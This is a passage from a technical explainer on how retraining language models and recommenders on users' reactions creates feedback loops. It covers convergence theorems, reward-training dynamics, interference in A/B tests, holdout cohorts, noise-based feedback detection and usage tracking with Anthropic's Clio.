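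### Neural networks and imperfect training

Strong convexity does not hold for neural networks. Swapping two interchangeable units in a network changes its weights but not its output. The best set of weights is therefore not unique, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one lowest point.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get round this by comparing models' predictions instead of their weights. They require the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions, which is true of squared error, even for a network whose loss is not convex in its weights. Retraining converges if

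√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how rare deployment can make any kind of input. ε again measures how strongly the data react, but now it measures their reaction to predictions, on a stricter scale. That result applies when the average of any two possible models is also a possible model. For neural networks trained on squared error, the left side doubles, and the proof shows only that retraining gets close to the stable model.

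One test of the theorem used simulated loan applicants, based on real credit records, and a network with only six hidden units. Applicants whom the model rated as risky were more likely to change features such as their number of credit lines. Retraining settled in the cases where the theorem predicted it would.

The theorem does not directly apply to language models, whose usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. The slope of this loss is 10 when that probability is 10% and a million when it is one in a million, so M has no upper limit unless the developer sets a minimum probability. The loss is also convex but not strongly convex, as Farina and Perdomo note.

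Hardt's language-model results avoid the problem by assuming that training finds the best prediction for every context. Real training stops early and uses limited data. With no fresh data, the formula predicts no change, but errors from limited samples and imperfect training, which it leaves out, can cause models trained on their own output to lose variety. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for limited data, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of values that describe each data point, so it offers no practical assurance for text.

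Stopping each retraining early can shrink the error over repeated rounds or only slow its growth. Suppose each retraining moves a model only halfway to its new best prediction. If users react against the model, with b = −1.2, complete retraining overshoots by more each time, but moving halfway cuts the error by 90% a round. If users' reactions reinforce the model, with b = 1.2, moving halfway only slows the growth of the error from 20% a round to 10%.

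Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version. In the example with b = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 for moving away from the previous version only slows the growth to 13% a round. The same penalty for moving away from the original version stops the growth, but the original's predictions then count five times as much as the stable signal in the final result.

The way a product samples text matters too. Hardt assumes that generated data follow the model's probabilities exactly, but developers can make likely words even likelier by lowering a setting called "temperature". Suppose a single word decides whether an answer is warm or plain, and the model chooses warm 55% of the time. If the company samples at a temperature of 0.8 and trains only on the results, warm answers reach 87% after ten rounds, although no user has expressed a preference. With 10% fresh data, half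 warm and half plain, the warm share still eventually settles at 88%. Returning the model to an even balance requires more than 20% fresh data.

### Users who remember earlier versions

In the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, the same model always produces the same data. Real users remember earlier versions, so their reaction to a new one depends on what they were used to. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, account for this by letting the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data:

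dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

where dₜ is the data in round t and Tr is a fixed rule for how they change.

Memory can prevent a loop from settling. In a version of the answer-length example, users want 100 words, plus 0.6 times the current length, plus 0.6 times the length they wanted in the previous round. Without the last term, answers would settle at 250 words. But each retraining sets the current length to what users wanted in the previous round, so the next length is 100 plus 1.2 times the current one, and answers grow without limit. In this example, memory lowers the limit on ε from 1 to one half.

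Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges if the data react weakly enough to both the model and the previous data. They also consider a company that keeps each version in use and retrains only once people's behaviour has nearly settled. This can take more rounds of deployment but fewer retrainings, especially when some groups react later than others.

Companies may retrain models on users' reactions before those reactions have settled. Cursor's five-hour cycle is too short for most programmers to adapt to each version. Meta's releases were weeks apart, but in Kirk's trial, ratings of an unchanged chatbot shifted over four weeks. A loop that looks stable over a few releases could therefore change once users adapt.

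### Training on rewards

Hardt's language-model results cover training that imitates data. If 55% of the examples are warm, the next model writes warm answers 55% of the time. But training on rewards moves a model towards whatever scores highest, so a small advantage in score can have a large effect on its answers.

Average reward is linear in the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers, so it has no curvature. The same was true in the example where the model flipped between −1 and 1 forever. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model adds curvature.

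Suppose the reference model writes equal shares of warm and plain answers, and users tire of whichever style is more common. If p is the share of warm answers, the warm style's lead in reward is 1 − 2p. With a penalty of strength c, the share that best balances reward and penalty is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 2p)/c))

With c = 1, a model that starts at 60% warm moves to 45%, then 52%, then 49%, and settles at 50%. With c = 0.25, the same model moves to 31%, then 82%, 7% and 97%, and eventually alternates between about 2% and 98%. The model settles only if c is greater than one half. Users react the same way in both cases, so whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the company trains on their reactions.

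Fresh data also has a weaker effect when users or a reward model select the rest. In the earlier example of users with a fixed 55% preference for warmth, 10% reference data left the model at 69% warm. Without selection, the same reference data would have brought it to 50%. So fresh data can remove the influence of the starting point without removing the bias from selection.

### Requests that disappear

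Hardt's fixed-share result holds however much deployment changes how often each context appears, as long as no context disappears. If a model can fit every context separately, its best answer to a tax question is the same whether 1% or 30% of questions are about tax. If nobody asks about tax, the data no longer determine the answer, and the model has to extrapolate from other subjects.

Departing users can cause this. In the worked example of refusals, the company started with 300 refused users, and half of those remaining left each round. In a formula, their share of the logs would never reach zero, but after nine rounds the company would expect fewer than one of them to remain. The theorem's condition could still hold mathematically when the company had no examples from these users left to train on. Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem is stricter, because it requires a limit on how rare any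 kind of input can become.

Users leaving can also matter when every context still appears in the data. Suppose people who want gentle answers and people who want blunt ones send identical prompts. If the second group leaves, the prompts look the same but the best answer to them changes. Hardt's result allows for changes in how often a prompt appears, but not in what the people who send it want. A company could reduce this problem if it knew more about each user, since the model could then treat the two groups' prompts as different contexts.

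Answers can disappear from the training data as well as requests. A completion tool that has learned to withhold a suggestion may be stable under retraining only because the training set can't include evidence that the suggestion would have been useful.

### Why some loops lock in

Hardt's convergence results assume that some part of the data lies outside the model's influence. They are compatible with the lock-in that Wei and colleagues found, where the model could end up producing any one kind of output, because that lock-in occurs under pure curation, where all the data come from the model and users' preferences follow its output. If a is zero in Hardt's formula, each round only rescales the model's predictions, so their ranking never changes, even if it was wrong at the start.

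The independent part of the data also has to keep enough weight. Suppose a company's data pool starts at 100 units and grows by 10% a round, but only 10 units of each addition are fresh. The fresh share of the pool then shrinks so quickly that about 36% of the original error never disappears. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, recycled evidence similarly outweighs new measurements once trust passes the critical level.

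A signal that the model can't influence isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt's main example is quality, but his proof requires only that the signal be independent of the model. If people have a lasting taste for flattery that didn't come from chatbots, that taste could also serve as the stable signal, and retraining would then converge on flattery.

### From current users to potential ones

Repeated retraining can settle on a model that suits a company's current users but not the people it hopes to attract. Rodemann and colleagues calculate how much worse a model could do on the wider population when earlier versions have influenced its training sample.

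The upper limit on the extra error grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model. If this share stays the same as a company gains users, collecting more data does not bring the limit down to zero. Retraining repeatedly on the same sample raises the limit further, and the limit can grow exponentially with the number of rounds if people and the model react strongly enough to each other.

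The researchers illustrate this with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in their records within 14 days. If a model is retrained on the changed records to predict long-term unemployment, its error on the whole population could exceed its error on the sample by up to about 0.30, with 95% confidence. The limited sample size accounts for 0.01 of this, and the changed records account for the other 0.29. On the same scale, predicting a 50% chance for everyone would produce an error of 0.69.

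These are worst-case limits, and the proofs assume strong convexity, so they can't supply a figure for a chatbot. But they do show that the more a model changes the people it learns from, the less a company can safely conclude from them about everyone else. In the analysis, the model trained before anyone had reacted has the strongest guarantee. The later data are still useful because the company can use the changes in its sample to estimate how many people in the wider population will react. A retrained version may serve potential users better than the original, but the company would need evidence from outside its current user base to establish that.

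## How to detect a feedback loop

A chatbot's approval rate can rise because the model improved, the mix of users changed, or the same users started judging answers differently. To detect a feedback loop, a company has to work out which of these happened and whether the deployed model caused it.

Suppose heavy users supply 50% of a chatbot's traffic and approve of 80% of its answers, while light users supply the rest and approve of 60%. Overall approval is 70%. If heavy users later supply 65% of the traffic, overall approval rises to 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 60% = 73%, although neither group's approval has changed.

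Fixed-weight reporting removes this effect by applying the original shares to the new approval rates. Here it gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60%, which is still 70%. More generally, let wₖ be group k's share of traffic and aₖ its approval rate, with a prime marking the later values. The change in overall approval is

Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)aₖ + Σwₖ(a′ₖ − aₖ) + Σ(w′ₖ − wₖ)(a′ₖ − aₖ)

The first sum is the effect of the changing mix, 3 points in the example. The second is the change within groups, which is all that fixed-weight reporting shows. The third matters only if approval changed by different amounts in different groups. If approval had fallen by two points in both groups, overall approval would have risen to 71%, while the fixed-weight figure would have fallen to 68%.

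A company should also report the effect of the user mix, because a model that attracts heavy users may be driving a feedback loop. The formula can't show whether the model or an advertising campaign attracted them.

Fixed weights also don't correct for changes in who belongs to each group. If programmers replace people seeking companionship among the heavy users, the group's approval can change even though no individual's has. People can also move between groups. Suppose a fifth of the light users' traffic comes from people who approve of 70% of answers, and they become just active enough to count as heavy users. Approval then falls to 78.3% among heavy users and 57.5% among light users, because the people who moved approved of more answers than the average light user but fewer than the average heavy user. The fixed-weight figure drops to 67.9%, although overall approval is still 70% and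 nobody has changed their mind. To avoid this, a company can assign people to groups by their behaviour before a release and keep them there.

Finding out whether the model caused a change requires an experiment or stronger assumptions. For language models, companies have documented short A/B tests, usage tracking and checks on old reward models. Researchers have studied training separate models for each group of users mainly in recommender systems, and random perturbation mainly in search engines. Hardt's method for estimating feedback from successive models is so far theoretical.

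### Holdout cohorts

To run a holdout experiment, a company randomly assigns users to groups, or arms, and keeps them there for months. It counts everyone it assigned, including those who leave. A full version has three arms:

- The frozen arm keeps the model that was current at the start.
- The live arm gets every new release, trained on records from the whole user base.
- The own-data arm gets a model retrained by the same method, but only on records from its own users.

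| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frozen arm, later against earlier | Outside events, plus users' adaptation to an unchanged model |
| Live arm against frozen arm, on the same date | The total effect of all updates, including changes in users that they caused |
| Own-data arm against live arm | The effect of training on one arm's records instead of everyone's |

The gap between the live and frozen arms may partly reflect improvements engineers made to the model that have nothing to do with user data. To isolate the feedback loop, the company can train an extra model on the frozen arm's records, using the same method and number of records as the own-data model. It doesn't have to release this extra model. Both models learn from randomly chosen users over the same period, but only the own-data model learns from records that newer versions helped to create.

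In the earlier example of warm and plain answers, five rounds of retraining raised the warm share to 62%, but it would have reached only 52.5% if the original version had written every pair. The difference of about 9.5 points comes from retraining each version on its predecessor's output.

The two models can differ because newer versions wrote different answers or because those versions changed the users. Giving both arms the same version at the end, as in the earlier proposal for detecting changed users, distinguishes between these explanations.

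### Why a shared training set spoils an A/B test

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one person's experience doesn't depend on which version other people get. This assumption fails if both versions keep learning from the same pool of records during the test, because the data each version produces then improves or worsens the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

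Suppose version A often tries unusual answers, which irritates users slightly but produces informative ratings, while version B avoids unusual answers. Before any retraining, A has 68% approval and B has 70%. Training entirely on A's records would raise either version's approval by 6 percentage points, and training entirely on B's would raise it by 2. The table shows the results of applying the paper's mathematical model to these numbers.

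| Test design | Version A | Version B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version serves everyone (the true comparison) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| Both arms share one training set | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| Each arm trains on its own half of the records | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Arms consist of whole countries | 73.5% | 72.5% | +1 |

With shared data, B benefits from A's experiments without annoying its own users, so the company would release the wrong version. Separate data removes this advantage but gives each version only half the records, which hurts A more because its records are more useful. Assigning whole countries to A or B works well if most of what a model learns about a user comes from other users in the same country. The table assumes that a quarter comes from other countries.

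Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items with four kinds of recommender. In the worst cases, sharing data between the arms of an experiment inflated the rate at which users accepted a recommender's suggestions almost tenfold. Keeping each arm's data separate reduced the bias, as did assigning similar users to arms in clusters. The most effective design in the main comparison also divided the items between the arms. This design is hard to apply to chatbots, which write their answers instead of picking them from a catalogue, though Meta could divide its AI characters in the same way.

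They also looked for the bias in a real test that promoted newly published content in some countries on a large recommender. Users in the other countries also saw more new content if their tastes overlapped with those of users in the treated countries, probably because the recommender had learned from the treated users which new items were good. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

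Separate training data creates its own statistical problem, which *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) shows with a simulated video site. The site ranked videos using predictions of how likely people were to finish them and how long they would watch, and the A/B test compared two ways of weighting these predictions. Si ran the test 100 times with 1.28 million users each time. The table gives the errors for one outcome, the difference between the arms in the share of short videos shown. "False alarms" is how often a significance test at the usual 5% level found a difference when both arms used the same weighting.

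| Training during the test | Average error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 points | 4% |
| No retraining in either arm | 1.1 points | 6% |
| Each arm's own data | 0.3 points | 94% |
| Weighted shared data | 0.2 points | 45% |

Separate data nearly removed the average error, but the standard deviation of individual results was 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 under the usual formula. The formula treats users as independent, but everyone in an arm gets the same model, so a chance difference in one model's training affects all of them. Adding users to each arm doesn't fix this if the models still diverge by chance. A company would need several arms for each training method, with each arm's model trained on its own data. With the spread in Si's simulation, averaging nine pairs of arms would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 points, but each model would have fewer records to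 learn from.

When the arms were unequal, with only 20% of users in the arm with the new weighting, the average error with separate data rose to 1.9 points, slightly more than with shared data. As a remedy, Brennan and colleagues describe running the test on two small arms of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

Si's own solution is weighted training, which uses all the records but counts some more than others. A separate model estimates how likely each record was to come from each arm. With equal arms, a record with a 60% chance of coming from the first arm gets a weight of 1.2 when training that arm's model and 0.8 when training the other's. For chatbots, weighting probably lets each model use less of the other arm's data, because a long answer often makes clear which arm it came from. The weights would then be close to 2 and 0, so each model would be trained almost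 entirely on its own arm's data.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in another simulation, where separate logs removed a bias that a shared log had entrenched but left each model with less data. A biased test can still be useful if it identifies the better algorithm, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies when it does. *BAFF* (2026) addresses the problem in tests of software that bids for advertising space.

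The interference arises only if the models retrain during the test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's A/B tests compared finished versions. Those tests should therefore have largely avoided the interference, but they couldn't measure how each version's data would affect later versions. At Cursor's fastest pace, a week-long test could span more than 30 retrainings, and the company would have to keep each arm's data separate.

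### Duration, sample size and cost

A holdout experiment has to cover enough retraining rounds and give users enough time to change. Meta would need 15 to 30 weeks for five releases. Cursor could produce five versions in about a day, but a test that short would miss slower changes in users, such as the attachment to warm chatbots that appeared mainly in the fourth week of Kirk's trial.

The number of ratings needed in each arm to detect a difference d in approval, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, is about

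n = 2p(1 − p) · 7.84 / d²

where p is the approval rate. At 70% approval, detecting a one-point difference takes about 33,000 ratings per arm. If users rate 1% of their exchanges, that means 3.3 million exchanges. The number is higher if the same people supply many of the ratings, and the formula doesn't account for chance differences between separately trained models.

Contamination makes the arms more alike. Someone in the frozen arm may use the live model through a work account, copy a colleague's prompts or read about new features. If people in the frozen arm have a fifth of their chats with the live model, a true difference of 5 points will look like 4. Assigning whole workplaces to the same arm reduces this but leaves fewer independent units to compare. Data can also leak between arms through shared parts of the system. For example, the own-data arm needs its own reward model, because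 a shared one would pass on what it had learned from other arms' conversations.

People in a holdout also get worse answers if the live model has improved. If the live model's approval rate is 3 points higher, the frozen arm gets 30,000 fewer satisfactory answers in every million. The company has to keep the old model running and can't ethically withhold safety fixes, so it may have to change the "frozen" version. It can limit the effect on the comparison by applying each fix to every arm at the same time and recording the date. In Si's simulation, training on less data had a small effect. With 20% of users in the new arm, its recommendations scored about 0.5% worse than if everyone had used the new weighting.

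A frozen arm can be a small share of users, since 1% of 100 million is a million people. An own-data arm has to produce enough data to train a good model, which is harder for a rare language or specialised task. The company can release people from the frozen arm after six months and replace them, but the replacements will already have used newer versions, so their results aren't a continuation of the first group's.

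### Adding small random changes

A company can sometimes detect feedback without keeping anyone on an old model. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a system's predictions and checking whether its later predictions correlate with the noise.

A search engine might predict which results are news partly from how often people click on them. If it displays likely news more prominently, those results get more clicks, which raises the next prediction. Successive predictions would be similar even without feedback, because a news story usually remains news the next day. Random noise added to a prediction has no connection with the story, so it can affect the next prediction only through feedback.

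Let ν (nu) be the noise added to one prediction and ŷ the prediction for the same item in the next period. If feedback is linear, its strength is

β = Cov(ŷ, ν) / Var(ν)

A β of 0.05 means that raising a prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.05. The standard error is about s/(σ√n), where n is the number of predictions and s and σ are the standard deviations of the next predictions and the noise. With 100,000 predictions, s = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.016, so a β of 0.05 would be detectable. Halving the noise would require four times as many predictions for the same standard error. More noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse (*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, 2015). Wager and colleagues show how to lower s by first subtracting the part of each next prediction that the current one explains.

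The researchers tried the method on records from a search engine's classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They added artificial feedback to the historical data using about half a dozen rules, then tested whether the method could recover it. The estimate came close to the true pattern, even though the rules broke one of the method's assumptions. The test shows that the method can work on realistic data, but the researchers did not report finding feedback in the live system. The method also can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount, because it relies on differences between items that received different noise.

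A company could test a chatbot for a feedback loop by varying a trait such as answer length. It could sort requests into 1,000 kinds, randomly make answers to each kind 5% longer or shorter, and retrain the model on the results. Here β is the fraction of each random change that the next version adopts. If answer lengths for each kind normally change between versions with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of β would be 10/(5√1,000), or about 0.06. The company could therefore detect a β of 0.2.

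The sample size is the number of kinds of request, since every exchange of the same kind gets the same change. The estimate would probably be too low, because a language model uses the same weights for all requests. A tendency it learns from the lengthened answers can also affect its answers to the kinds of request whose answers were shortened, which reduces the difference between the two groups.

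### Estimating feedback from three versions

Hardt shows that, under strong assumptions, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of feedback. In the earlier answer-length example, users wanted 100 words plus half the current length, and the first three versions wrote answers of 100, 150 and 175 words. Dividing the second increase (25 words) by the first (50 words) gives a feedback strength of 0.5.

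The company can then calculate in advance where retraining will settle. If every change is half the previous one, the total change is 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100 words, so the length will settle at 200. If training includes Hardt's penalty δ on large predictions, the company has to multiply the ratio of the changes by 1 + δ to get the strength of the feedback. When a model makes many predictions, Hardt's formula combines their ratios, with the most weight on the predictions that changed most at first. If feedback differs between kinds of request, the company can calculate each kind separately.

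The method fails if something else changes between versions. Suppose exams begin before the second retraining, and users want 20 extra words for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The third version then writes 195 words instead of 175. The changes are now 50 and 45, so the estimated feedback is 0.9 and the predicted final length is 600 words. In fact, the feedback is still 0.5, and if users keep wanting the extra words, the length will settle at 240.

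Changes in the strength of the feedback also distort the estimate. If users begin to adapt more strongly, and the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the third version writes 190 words and the estimate is 0.8. Hardt shows that in such cases the ratio can't isolate the strength of the feedback without some knowledge of how the environment or the users' responses are changing.

A frozen arm could supply some of that information. Its users keep getting 100-word answers, so they want 150 words before the exams and 170 afterwards. Subtracting this 20-word difference from the third version's 195 words restores the correct estimate of 0.5. The correction assumes that exams affect both arms equally.

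Commercial releases are also hard to test because companies often change the training method or the underlying model along with the data. These changes would distort the ratio in the same way as the exams. The method works best in early rounds, while the model is still changing noticeably. By the sixth round of the example, the length changes by less than 2 words, so small measurement errors could determine the result.

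### Tracking use without reading every chat

Usage tracking can show which groups and tasks to examine, though it can't establish cause by itself. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), uses a language model to identify features of each conversation, such as the topic, and then clusters similar conversations. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and the tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. Analysts can also colour a map of the clusters by size, growth or the share of refused requests.

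Clio protects privacy by instructing its models to leave out private details when summarising, discarding groups with too few conversations or accounts, and running a final check to remove summaries that still reveal too much. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could be extracted from Clio's output.

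In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so weekly runs would cost about $2,500 a year. Classification errors can still hide part of a decline in a small category. If the other 6% of chats were spread evenly over 19 wrong categories, a task with a true share of 1% would be reported as 1.25%. If its true share halved, the reported share would fall only to 0.78%.

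Clio's minimum group size makes departures especially hard to detect. As people with a certain need leave, their group may become too small to appear in the reports just when the company should investigate it. Analysts therefore need to check which groups have vanished as well as which have shrunk.

The measuring tool can also change, since Anthropic planned to keep moving Clio to its latest Claude models and a new model may sort the same conversations differently. To distinguish this from a change in use, a company can have the new model re-sort an old sample. At the time of the paper, Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default, so Clio's published results describe how people used Claude, not a deployment loop.

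### Which quantities to watch

Each task's share of requests is the simplest quantity to track. The company should keep the categories and units the same, record the number of requests as well, and compare the traffic with the training set.

To find out whether refusals drive people away, a company needs to follow accounts over time. It could extend Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts by recording who returns within 30 days, instead of who sends another message. Clio's ordinary reports describe groups of conversations, so the company would need a separate system that follows accounts internally and publishes only totals. It should also count later requests for the same task, to identify users who stay after a refusal but stop asking for that kind of help.

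One measure of prompt diversity is the effective number of topics, which is e raised to the power of the topic entropy. Four equally common topics give a value of 4. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the value falls to about 2.6. Calculating this for individual users as well as for all traffic helps, because new users can make overall traffic more varied while each person's requests become narrower.

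A drop in an old reward model's accuracy on new comparisons can also reveal a shift, as it did at Meta. To find the cause, a company can collect answers from the old and new versions of the deployed model to both old and new prompts, and have current annotators judge all four sets. If the reward model's accuracy falls only on the new prompts, the requests have probably changed. If it falls only on the new version's answers, the deployed model's behaviour is the more likely cause. A fall on all four sets suggests that the annotators' standards or tastes have shifted.

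Some of the monitored quantities should not be part of the reward, like the editing rate that Jackson and colleagues monitored at Cursor. But monitoring many quantities produces false alarms. If a company tests 100 of them every week at the 5% level, about five will look significant each week even when nothing has changed. When a quantity triggers an alarm, the company can check it in a frozen arm, where users still get an old version of the model. If the quantity moved by the same amount there, the new versions probably did not cause the change.
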